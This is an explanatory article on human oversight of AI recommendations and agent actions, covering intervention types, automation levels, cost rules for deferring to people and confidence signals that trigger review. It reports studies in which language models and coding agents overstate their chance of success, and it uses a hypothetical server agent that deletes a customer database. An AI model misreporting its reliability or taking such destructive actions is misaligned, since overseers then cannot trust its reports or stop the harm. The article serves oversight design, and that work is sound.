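# Human oversight of AI recommendations: when a person should intervene and how to detect it

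## Selection, recommendation and the kinds of human intervention

Human oversight of AI recommendations is the practice of letting a person check, change or replace a choice that an AI system makes from a set of options. By 2019, recommender systems (programs that rank items for people) had long since spread beyond film and shopping sites, and Rakova and Chowdhury's *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) listed access to jobs and the choice of a doctor or treatment among the things they influenced. AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps, can also act on their own choices, such as by placing an order or sending an email.

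Adding a person improves safety only if the person chooses better than the system would have. A case that the AI is likely to get wrong may be one that a person would get wrong too.

### From candidates to outcome

A selection task means choosing one or more items from a set of candidates. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to book three nights in a quiet Lisbon hotel for under €180 a night. The assistant searches the booking sites and finds 140 candidates, each a hotel with an available room. It gives each hotel a score that estimates how well it fits the request, ranks the hotels by score, then chooses the top one and pays for the booking.

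The assistant picks the hotel x with the highest score s(x). The user would want the hotel with the highest u(x), where u(x) is how good the hotel really is for her. The booking goes wrong when these are different hotels. Errors further down the ranking, such as putting hotel 90 above hotel 91, don't matter here because the assistant books only the top hotel.

A recruiter might have 200 applications and time for 80 telephone interviews. A system scores and ranks the applications and proposes the top 80, and the invitations go out. The order around the cutoff is what matters in this task, because an applicant ranked 95th who should have been 60th loses an interview.

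The stage at which a person intervenes limits which errors they can correct. A recruiter who reads only the 80 proposed names can reject an unsuitable applicant but will never see the good one ranked 95th. A user who picks from the assistant's top three hotels cannot choose one that the search missed.

Users' choices also affect later scores. In the model that Rakova and Chowdhury use, the system shows a few items from a large pool, the user clicks on some of them, and the clicks update the system before the next round. They treat clicks as an imperfect measure of what people want. If a user accepts a hotel because she is in a hurry, that choice will still influence next month's ranking.

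### The user and the professional

The hotel is for the user, so her preferences determine the right choice. If she hates noise, a room above a nightclub is the wrong booking, even though another guest might be happy with it. She can misread a listing or regret her own pick, so she is no authority on facts such as whether the hotel has a lift, but nobody is better placed to know what she wants. She may also have private information, meaning relevant facts that the AI lacks, such as a plan to visit a cousin across the river.

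The recruiter judges someone else's case. Whether an applicant would do the job well depends on the applicant and the job, not on whether the recruiter likes them. The recruiter must also follow the employer's criteria and discrimination law. So when a recruiter replaces one of the system's picks, the recruiter may be wrong too, and somebody has to find out later which choice was better. By contrast, when a user replaces a hotel the assistant picked, the replacement is itself fairly strong evidence that the assistant chose badly.

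Some cases mix the two. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. An AI system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may keep the prescription because the patient is in acute pain, or change it because the patient had never told her about the condition. The physician must judge the medical question of how steroids affect a diabetic, but how much the pain matters is at least partly for the patient to decide.

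Natarajan and colleagues use the example differently, to ask who makes the decision. They contrast the physician with a video recommender that takes corrections from people but decides by itself what to show. They argue that accuracy is a fair measure of the recommender's success, but that the measure for the physician's system has to include outcomes for the people involved, such as their health. But who makes the decision is a separate question from whose preferences count. Whether a hotel assistant books by itself or waits for its user to decide, the right hotel is the one that suits the user.

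### Five ways to step in

An intervention is any human act that can change the AI's selection. Five acts cover most cases.

| Intervention | Who starts it | Booking a hotel | Shortlisting applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | The system, which waits for a yes | The user confirms the room before the assistant pays | The recruiter signs off the 80 names before invitations go out |
| Override | The person | The user swaps the proposed hotel for another | The recruiter moves the applicant at rank 95 onto the list |
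| Answer a question | The system | The user explains whether quiet matters more than a short walk | The recruiter explains whether military service counts as management experience |
| Receive a deferred case | The system | The user picks between two hotels because the choice turns on her taste | The recruiter decides on an applicant with a foreign diploma that the system has rarely met |
| Take over | Usually the person | The user closes the assistant and books for herself | The recruiter reads all 200 applications |

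The column on who starts the intervention matters because a system that starts it needs a trigger, a signal or rule for calling the person in. An override has no such trigger, so it happens only if the person notices a problem unprompted. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have a term for part of this question. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis from North Carolina State University, uses "invocation authority" for the power to decide when automation comes into play.

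The acts also differ in who makes the final selection. When a user answers a question about noise, the assistant rescores the hotels and still makes the choice, whereas a recruiter who receives a deferred case makes the choice herself. Deferral is narrower than abstention. A system abstains when it declines to act on its own selection, regardless of who or what handles the case next, but it defers to a particular person because it predicts that this person will choose better. On a list with 80 places, every override is a swap. If the recruiter adds the applicant at rank 95, someone else drops out, often without the recruiter giving that second person much thought.

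Taking over is the most drastic of the five, and it needs time. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, recalls the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot's inputs had put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed, and none of the three crew members who were watching noticed. They tried to abort the landing at 100 feet, but it was too late. Sheridan adds that people generally need time to work out what has gone wrong before they can recover control, sometimes much more than the designers expect. A recruiter has days rather than seconds to take over, but she also must first find out what the system has already done.

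Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines intervention more strictly, as a temporary change for one case or period, after which the system resumes. In his example of an office coffee machine, turning the knob for one stronger cup is an intervention, while changing the preset for everyone is a reconfiguration. The distinction is useful in practice, since a recruiter who corrects the same misreading of a diploma every week should have someone repair the system instead. Herrmann also ranks interventions by mental effort, from rejecting an output up to changing a rule while monitoring its side effects in other cases. He derived the ranking from theory and did not test it on users.

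### Levels of automation and "the loop"

The older way to sort these arrangements is by level. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to.

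Sheridan's 2014 version has nine levels, and the hotel assistant can operate at nearly any of them. At level 3 it ranks the hotels for the user, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it books that hotel if she approves, and at level 6 it books it unless she vetoes within a set time. At level 7 it books the hotel and tells her, at level 8 it tells her only if she asks, and at level 9 it ignores her.

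The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale, because it changes what happens when the user doesn't respond. If she is asleep when the message arrives, a level 5 assistant books nothing, while a level 6 assistant books the room. From level 7 upwards, she can override the assistant only by cancelling the booking, if the hotel allows it.

A single number for a system's level of automation doesn't show how that level varies between functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore asked which functions to automate as well as how far. Four-stage models of this sort separate gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The recruiter's system might gather and analyse information without human help, propose a list for her to amend, and leave her to send the invitations.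 Its level of automation would then be high for the first two stages, middling for the decision and lowest for the action. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it, as when the recruiter reads a ranking of applications instead of the applications themselves.

Recent scales for AI agents start from the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or a consequential step that needs approval. An observer can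 only watch and press an emergency stop. For example, an assistant choosing a hotel would ask a consultant what she values in one, but would ask an approver only to confirm the hotel it had already picked.

The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale, which ranks the user's role, with an older one that ranks the AI's role. "Consultant" describes nearly opposite arrangements on the two scales, since it refers to the AI at level 2 of the older scale and to the user at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale.

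Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. They also propose measuring an agent's autonomy by running it without a user, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes a set standard. This procedure assumes that involvement helps, but they acknowledge elsewhere that a user may make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow. An autonomy level therefore describes who may act and when, but not whether their action improves the result.

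Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to single scales for a different reason. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A hotel assistant would come close to this if it searched every site unaided, kept to a price ceiling set by its user and booked only rooms with free cancellation.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are used even more loosely. In debates about weapons, a human in the loop must set off the action and a human on the loop can abort it, which corresponds roughly to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan's scale. In machine learning, "human-in-the-loop" often refers to people who label data for a model. Natarajan and colleagues reserve it for systems in which the AI decides and people only guide it, which excludes systems in which a physician makes every decision herself.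 Sheridan argues that being in the loop was never a yes-or-no matter. A reader told that a hiring system "keeps a human in the loop" still doesn't know whether the recruiter approves its output, overrides it or only receives a copy.

### Coverage, calibration and the baselines

Suppose that 80 of the recruiter's 200 applicants are suitable, and that someone knows which ones. Real employers don't, because they never learn how the applicants they declined would have done. A decision is right if it invites a suitable applicant or declines an unsuitable one. Without human intervention, the system gets 168 of the 200 decisions right, or 84%.

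Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without a person. If it decides 150 applications and passes the 50 it is least sure of to the recruiter, coverage is 75%. If it gets 138 of those 150 right, its selective accuracy, the accuracy on the cases it keeps, is 92%. It would have got 30 of the other 50 right, or 60%.

Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the hotel assistant attaches 80% confidence to 50 bookings over a few years and 40 of them suit the user, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 suit her, it is overconfident. Herrmann and others also use the word for a person's adjustment of trust to a system's actual reliability. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful trigger for intervention. A shortlisting system that attached 84% confidence to every one of the 200 decisions would be perfectly calibrated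 on this pool, but its confidence scores would not help identify the 50 decisions the recruiter should see.

Judging whether passing on those 50 was worthwhile requires a baseline. Three are in use: the human alone, the AI alone, and the better of the two. The AI alone is full automation, in which the selection takes effect without any human act, and here it gets 168 right. Two hypothetical recruiters, Ana and Ben, would each get 150 right if they read all 200 applications unaided, so the third baseline is the AI's 168, whichever of them the firm employs.

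Ana is good at the unusual applications that the system finds hard. She gets 36 of the 50 right, for a total of 174, which beats every baseline. Researchers call this result complementarity. Ben is good at the routine applications, which he no longer sees. He gets 26 of the 50 right, for a total of 164. A study that compared this with Ben's unaided 150 would report a success. But full automation would have made four more correct decisions without the cost of his time, because the system would have got 30 of those 50 applications right.

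## When an intervention is worth its cost

Ana improved the result on the 50 hard applications and Ben made it worse, although the system was equally unsure of those applications in both cases. Even Ana's help may not be worth having, depending on how much a wrong decision costs the firm and how much her time costs.

### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that the AI's selection is right, and h the chance that the choice is right after a person intervenes. Let L be the loss from a wrong choice and c the cost of intervening. Under full automation the expected loss is L(1 − p). With an intervention it is L(1 − h) + c. Intervening is therefore better when

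L(h − p) > c

All four numbers describe a single case, and h describes the final choice, which the person makes after seeing the AI's selection. If a user approves every hotel her assistant proposes, her h equals p, no matter how well she would have chosen on her own.

Suppose a user is travelling through Portugal and her assistant books the hotels. She values the harm from a wrong hotel, in money and bad nights, at €200, and the time it takes to check a booking at €5. In Porto, two hotels look almost identical and the assistant is 60% confident in its pick. She has never been to Porto and can learn little more from the listings, so checking would raise the chance of a right choice only to 62%. The gain is 200 × 0.02, or €4, which is less than the value of her time. In Lisbon the assistant is 90% confident, but she plans to visit a cousin across the river and would notice if the hotel made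 that difficult. Checking would raise the chance to 97%, a gain of €14, so she should check the Lisbon booking.

So the assistant should book the Porto hotel on its own and ask her about Lisbon, even though it is much less confident about Porto. Choosing a hotel in Porto is about as hard for her as for the assistant.

Software designers have long made this kind of comparison. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome and used those values to set two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold and acted above the upper one. In between, it asked, because an unnecessary question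 would do less harm than an unwanted appointment.

Horvitz also let the values change with circumstances, since an unwanted action is worse when the user is absorbed in another task. The value of c can change too. If the question about Lisbon reaches the traveller during a meeting and costs her €20 instead of €5, the assistant should also book that hotel without asking.

### Chow's rule

An older rule from pattern recognition does not use h. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a recognition system should refuse to classify an input. Refusing has a smaller cost than an error, and the system should refuse when the expected cost of classifying is higher than the cost of refusing. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its usual form, where an error has a cost of 1, refusing has a cost of c, and the system rejects the input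 if the highest class probability is at most 1 − c.

This is the basic rule with h = 1. If an intervention always produces the right choice, the condition becomes L(1 − p) > c, which rearranges to

p < 1 − c/L

The threshold for the traveller's hotels is 1 − 5/200, or 0.975. Porto and Lisbon both fall below it, so the assistant would ask about both. It would treat Porto as the more important question because it would value her check at €80 there and €20 in Lisbon. The true gains are €4 for Porto and €14 for Lisbon.

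Chow's rule is correct under his assumption that a refusal costs a fixed amount whatever happens next. The next step after a refusal need not involve a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the example of a recommender that falls back on a popularity ranking. If the fallback has the same probability h of being right on every case, a confidence threshold is still the best rule, but the threshold drops to h − c/L. For a second opinion that is right on 95% of bookings of every kind, the threshold would be 0.925.

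The rule fails when h varies from case to case, as it usually does, since a vague listing or a blurred scan makes the choice harder for people too. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, point out that most earlier work on "learning to defer" still assigned the same penalty to every deferred case and included no human experts.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds an upper limit on c. When there are only two candidates, a coin toss is right half the time and loses €100 on average, so a refusal that costs more than €100 is never worthwhile. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors.

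### Limited reviewer time

A reviewer often has time for only some of the cases worth reviewing. For example, an assistant might have five hotels to book before a traveller boards her flight, when she has time to check only two.

| Booking | p | h | Gain from her check, 200(h − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seville | 0.70 | 0.85 | €30 |
| Madrid | 0.80 | 0.88 | €16 |
| Lisbon | 0.90 | 0.97 | €14 |
| Porto | 0.60 | 0.62 | €4 |
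| Granada | 0.55 | 0.50 | −€10 |

She should check the bookings with the highest expected gain first. Checking Seville and Madrid gains €46. If the assistant sent her the two bookings it was least sure of, Granada and Porto, her checks would leave her €6 worse off before counting her time. Lisbon is also worth checking, but she doesn't have time for it, so the time limit has the same effect as raising c from €5 to about €15. If some checks take longer than others, she should rank them by gain per minute.

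Okati and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a fixed model and a cap on the share of cases that people may handle. The best policy sends a case to a person when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a threshold that depends on the cap.

A cap is also useful when reviews and errors can't be measured in the same units, as with a radiologist's minutes and missed tumours. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three ways to set up a reject rule: assign a loss to each rejection, set a maximum error rate for the cases the system keeps, or set a minimum coverage. All three lead to a cutoff on the system's expected loss. Like Chow, they left out how well people handle the rejected cases, so their result doesn't remove the need to know h.

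Reviewers can also choose which parts of a case to spend time on. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the peer review of scientific papers into ten aspects. A language model assessed all ten, and a rule selected which ones a human should also assess. In the simplest version of the rule, a human assessment is worth more when the aspect matters more to the final decision and when the AI's assessments leave more uncertainty about it. On about 3,400 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, the method performed about as well as full human review with 20–30% of the human input. However, Tan and colleagues treated the human assessments as correct, so their result shows how to save reviewers' effort when the reviewers are right.

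A larger workload can also lower h. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent or rushed. If adding Lisbon to the traveller's list made her a little careless and lowered h by 0.05 in both Seville and Madrid, the third check would gain €14 but lose €20.

### The cost of waiting

A case may also become more expensive while it waits for a person. If each hour of delay costs w and the person takes t hours to answer on average, intervening is worthwhile only when L(h − p) exceeds c + wt. If the price of the Lisbon room rose by €3 an hour and the traveller took four hours to reply, her check would cost €17, more than the €14 it is worth.

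Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several AI agents that can all ask the same person for information. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search past records for it, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work to do loses less by waiting for an answer, so it may be right to ask at once even when an idle agent should search first.

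They also proved that no score calculated from each task separately can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, one agent has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Another has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. If these are the only two agents, the person should answer the urgent question first. But if there is a third agent whose answer is not in the records, the person should start with the agent that has the 10% chance. The agent with the urgent task will probably find its own answer in the meantime, so the person can help the third agent next.

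In Wang and colleagues' model, answering questions strictly by urgency is optimal once no search can succeed and the agents have no other work left. Working down a ranked list therefore suits a pile of applications better than a queue of agents that might answer their own questions. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so the results concern cost and delay rather than h.

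### Choices that can be undone

If a choice is easy to reverse, L is only the cost of undoing it later. Suppose the Lisbon hotel offers free cancellation and rebooking would take time the traveller values at €10. The gain from checking in advance is €10 × 0.07, or 70 cents, so the assistant should book without a check.

This works only if she finds the mistake before the cancellation deadline. If she would find it half the time, the average loss from a wrong hotel is €105, the gain from her check is €7.35, and the assistant should ask her after all. The problem is worse in shortlisting. A recruiter could reverse a rejection for weeks, but she is unlikely to learn that she should, because nobody interviews the rejected applicants.

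*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes in a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. In the cost rule, reversibility is part of the risk because it helps determine L.

A system can also make its own choices easier to undo. When LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week instead of guessing an appointment. Horvitz recommended doing less in such cases, partly to spare users the work of undoing a wrong guess. Similarly, a hotel assistant could reserve a refundable room and then ask its user. The reservation would also hold the room, so waiting for her answer would do little harm.

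### The usual argument for a human in the loop

The usual argument for adding a person to an AI system needs four premises:

1. The person knows or judges something relevant that the AI does not.
2. The cases in which this matters reach the person.
3. The person acts correctly on those cases.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.

The first premise is nearly always true when the question is about a user's own tastes, but it is less certain for a professional who reads the same file as the AI. Even when it is true, it shows only that h could be higher than p. The other premises are easy to take for granted, but they need defending too.

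Whether the second premise holds depends on what triggers the intervention and when the person steps in. It fails when the system ranks a good applicant too low for the recruiter to see.

The third premise concerns what the person will do when called. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a version in which an AI can ask for human oversight at a cost, and the human can correct it only by shutting it down. Asking is worthwhile only if the expected loss that a shutdown would avert, minus the cost of overseeing, exceeds the cost of asking. If the human would not oversee the AI even when asked, asking adds a cost and brings no benefit. Asking is even worse if she would shut the AI down while it was doing something useful.

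Trying to satisfy the second premise can undermine the third. A more sensitive trigger catches more of the cases where the person is needed, but it also sends her more routine ones, and she may read all of them less carefully.

Small failures at each step can cancel the whole gain from intervention. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 bookings, and in 40 of them it picks a wrong hotel that the user could correct. The trigger sends 400 bookings to users for checking, including 20 of the 40 wrong ones, and users correct 15. Each correction saves €200, for a total of €3,000, and the 400 checks cost €2,000, leaving a net gain of €1,000. But if users also replace six good hotels with bad ones, the saving falls to €1,800, and full automation would have been cheaper.

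### Hard cases for the rule

A person can be worth calling in even if they make more errors than the AI on average. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer et al., 2019) compares doctors with an algorithm at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%. Someone who applied the cost rule to these averages would automate every diagnosis.

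But the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, and its error rate on a small set of others was far above its average. Dividing the images between the algorithm and the doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because the doctors had fewer images to read and more than one could look at each. Dividing them this way requires some way to tell the images apart beforehand. Without one, the choice has to be based on average error rates, and the algorithm should read every image.

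Whether review is worth its cost is harder to judge when catastrophes are very rare. For example, an agent that maintains a company's servers might issue one command in 100,000 that would destroy the customer database and lose the company €10 million, an expected loss of €100 per command. A reviewer who catches half of these commands saves €50 per review on average, far more than the €5 each review costs, even though almost every command she reads is harmless.

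Suppose she also blocks one harmless command in 1,000, at a cost of €100 each time. She now makes about 100 errors for every one the agent makes, so h is lower than p and L(h − p) is negative. Her reviews are still worthwhile, because her wrongful blocks cost only about 10 cents per command on average. The basic rule gives the wrong answer because it uses a single L for every kind of error. When errors differ in cost, a review is worthwhile if it lowers the expected loss by more than c.

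The result also depends on how many dangerous commands the reviewer catches. If she catches one in 25 instead of half, each review saves less than €4 and is not worth its cost. Dangerous commands are so rare that the company would struggle to find out which figure was right. It could avoid needing to know by reviewing only commands that permanently delete data. If these make up 1% of all commands and include every dangerous one, the expected loss per reviewed command is €10,000, and even a reviewer who catches one in 25 saves about €400 per review.

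The loss may also fall on someone other than the reviewer. Suppose rereading an application costs €10 of a recruiter's time and raises the chance of a right decision by 0.1. If wrongly declining a suitable applicant costs the employer €20, because another good one is available, rereading gains an average of €2. That is less than the €10 it costs, so she should skip it. If L also includes the applicant's own loss of €2,000, the average gain is €202, and rereading is worth the cost. This calculation doesn't determine whose losses belong in L. A recruiter who decides for herself when to reread will probably do so too rarely, since she spends the time and the applicant bears most of the loss.

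Raghu and colleagues multiply the algorithm's losses by a weight λ, which is above 1 if people mind an algorithm's mistakes more than a doctor's. Even a modest weight can change the decision. With λ at 1.5, the traveller's check in Porto is worth €44 instead of €4. But a high weight does not justify reviewing every image, because there is no loss to multiply on images where the algorithm makes no errors.

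## Low confidence as a reason to call a person

Applying the cost rule requires p, the chance that the AI's selection is right, for each case. Systems estimate p with a confidence signal, a number that should be higher when the selection is more likely to be right. The system acts on its selection if the signal is at or above a threshold and calls a person if it is below. Like Chow's rule, this trigger does not take h into account, so at best it finds the cases the AI is likely to get wrong.

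### Sources of confidence

A system that scores candidates can compute two signals from the scores alone. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Entropy measures how widely the system spreads its probability across the candidates. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when every candidate has an equal share.

Margin and entropy can rank uncertainty differently. Suppose a hotel assistant gives two hotels in Faro a 50% chance each of being the best one for its user. In Braga it gives one hotel 50% and five others 10% each. The margin is zero in Faro and 40 points in Braga, so Faro looks less certain. But Braga has the higher entropy, 2.16 bits against 1, because any of six hotels could be the best. A tiny margin may also mean only that both hotels would suit the user about equally, so it hardly matters which one the assistant books.

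Observation counts, such as how many guests have reviewed a hotel or how many bookings a user has made, measure how much data a prediction is based on. Disagreement among models is another signal. A developer trains several models on the same data from different random starting points and uses the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty.

For a language model, a developer with access to token probabilities (a token is a word or part of a word) can also use the probability of the chosen answer as a signal. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) treats this probability as a strong baseline because it needs no extra computation. Without that access, the developer can ask the model to state its confidence, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) also describes semantic entropy,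 which groups free-text answers by meaning before measuring their spread, so "near the river" and "by the water" would count as the same answer.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be badly calibrated and still rank cases well. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

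Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, give an extreme example of overconfidence. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, with a probability for each. They kept 87 after an audit. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems (10.3%). Its ratings still ranked the problems it solved above those it didn't more often than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely, but there is little doubt that the model was overconfident.

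Which property matters depends on how the system sets its threshold. If reviewers have time for 20 cases a day, the system only needs to rank cases well enough to send them the 20 least certain. If the threshold weighs the harm of an error against the burden of a review, as in Chow's rule, the confidence values have to be accurate. A rule that called a mathematician whenever confidence fell below 50% would not have called one for any of these 87 problems, although the model failed on 78 of them.

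Records of past outcomes can be used to correct poor calibration. If selections with a stated confidence of 60% have been right 10% of the time, the system can treat 60% as 10%. This kind of correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so it can't fix confidence scores that rank them badly.

### How well language models' confidence finds their errors

The evidence from 2026 is mixed and depends heavily on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap was largest on hard tasks. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models stated 34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%. On easy science and reading questions, nearly all of them were underconfident. A system that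 used a single confidence threshold for both kinds of task would therefore call a person too rarely on the hard ones and too often on the easy ones.

Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions by the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that some small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they are right,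 so a confidence threshold cannot pick out the answers a person should check.

Agents that carry out long tasks seem to be a harder case. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to each of three coding models from late 2025. A second copy of each model then inspected the code for each task and estimated the chance that it was correct.

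GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average and succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, so a developer who reviewed the least certain code would have found only slightly more failures than one who picked code at random. Estimates made before any code existed ranked the tasks slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a model becomes more confident when it inspects plausible-looking code, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

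Other signals sometimes work better than stated confidence. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model classified 89.7% of its own answers as true, but only 41.9% were correct. The AUROC was 0.427, worse than chance, so a trigger based on this signal would have been more likely to send a correct answer for review than a wrong one. The entropy of the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.599, better but still weak.

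Agreement among repeated answers has a similar record. When *SCOPE* (2026) used two fairly small models to judge which of two answers was better, agreement among five samples ranked errors no better than chance in five of six tests, while an entropy signal scored between 0.68 and 0.81. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) got better results from three models that reason at length before answering. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.713 for one statement of confidence, 0.706 for agreement between two samples, and 0.842 for a simple average of agreement and stated confidence over two samples. The gain was smaller in the humanities, from 0.685 to 0.749.

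None of these figures carry over to a hotel assistant or a shortlisting system. The developer of either system has to test the signal on past cases with known outcomes.

### When a higher threshold raises accuracy

Raising the threshold reduces coverage, and in exchange selective accuracy ought to go up. Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem gives the exact condition for it never to go down. Take any two confidence levels a and b, with a lower than b. The cases with confidence from a up to b must be no more accurate, on average, than the cases at b or above:

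average accuracy when a ≤ confidence < b  ≤  average accuracy when confidence ≥ b

The proof uses only weighted averages. Raising the threshold from a to b drops the cases in between and keeps those at b or above. Accuracy before the change was a weighted average of the two groups' accuracies. If the dropped cases were no more accurate than the kept ones, that average was no higher than the kept cases' accuracy, so raising the threshold cannot lower accuracy. If the dropped cases were more accurate, the average was higher than the kept cases' accuracy, so raising the threshold lowers accuracy. The condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient.

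Suppose an assistant makes 300 bookings, 100 each at low, medium and high confidence. It gets 60% of the low-confidence bookings right, 90% of the medium-confidence ones and 80% of the high-confidence ones.

| Bands kept | Right bookings | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 230 of 300 | 76.7% |
| Middle and high | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| High only | 80 of 100 | 80% |

The first increase in the threshold removes the worst bookings, and the second removes the best ones. After the second increase, users also have to check the middle band, where they would improve on the assistant only if they were right more than 90% of the time.

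Doku recommends sorting past cases into confidence bands and looking for such inversions before using a threshold. This test is slightly stricter than the theorem. If four equal bands are 60%, 80%, 70% and 95% accurate, the second and third are in the wrong order, but selective accuracy still rises each time the threshold rises by a band, from 76.3% to 81.7%, 82.5% and 95%. Small bands can also produce inversions by chance. In Khaitan and colleagues' data, the success rate rises from band to band and then drops to zero in the top one, which contains only one problem.

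He concedes that the theorem is simple and roughly amounts to requiring that confidence mean what it should. He is more interested in why the condition fails. In one case the cause was just a poor formula. On a set of advertising data, confidence scores were calculated with hand-picked weights, and customers in the low band bought 9.31% of the time while those in the middle band bought 6.92% of the time. A model trained on the same information put the bands in the right order.

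### Too little data and changed circumstances

Other failures are harder to fix. Doku distinguishes structural uncertainty, which comes from having too few observations, from contextual uncertainty, which comes from circumstances the system doesn't observe, such as a change in what the user wants. A hotel assistant faces structural uncertainty with a first-time user, and contextual uncertainty with a user who has 60 past bookings but now travels with a baby. If the assistant based its confidence on the number of past bookings, it would be more confident about the second user, even though that user's history has become misleading.

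He tested the distinction on MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings from the 1990s. A model predicted how many stars each user would give a film. He removed up to a quarter of the predictions in steps, starting with the least certain. At each step he measured the error on the rest in stars, giving extra weight to large misses. In one test the users were new to the system, so confidence depended on how many ratings each film had. In another, the model learned from earlier ratings and predicted later ones, and confidence depended on the user's or the film's number of ratings, whichever was smaller.

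| Predictions removed | New users, by counts | Later ratings, by counts | Later ratings, by disagreement among five models | Later ratings, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 | 1.028 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 | 1.026 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 | 1.024 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 | 1.025 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 | 1.028 |

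For new users, the error falls at every step. For later ratings, it dips from 1.027 to 1.021 and then rises to 1.035, which is worse than removing nothing. By that point, the predictions being removed by count are better than the ones being kept. Using disagreement among five models works much better, with one small rise in error at 20%.

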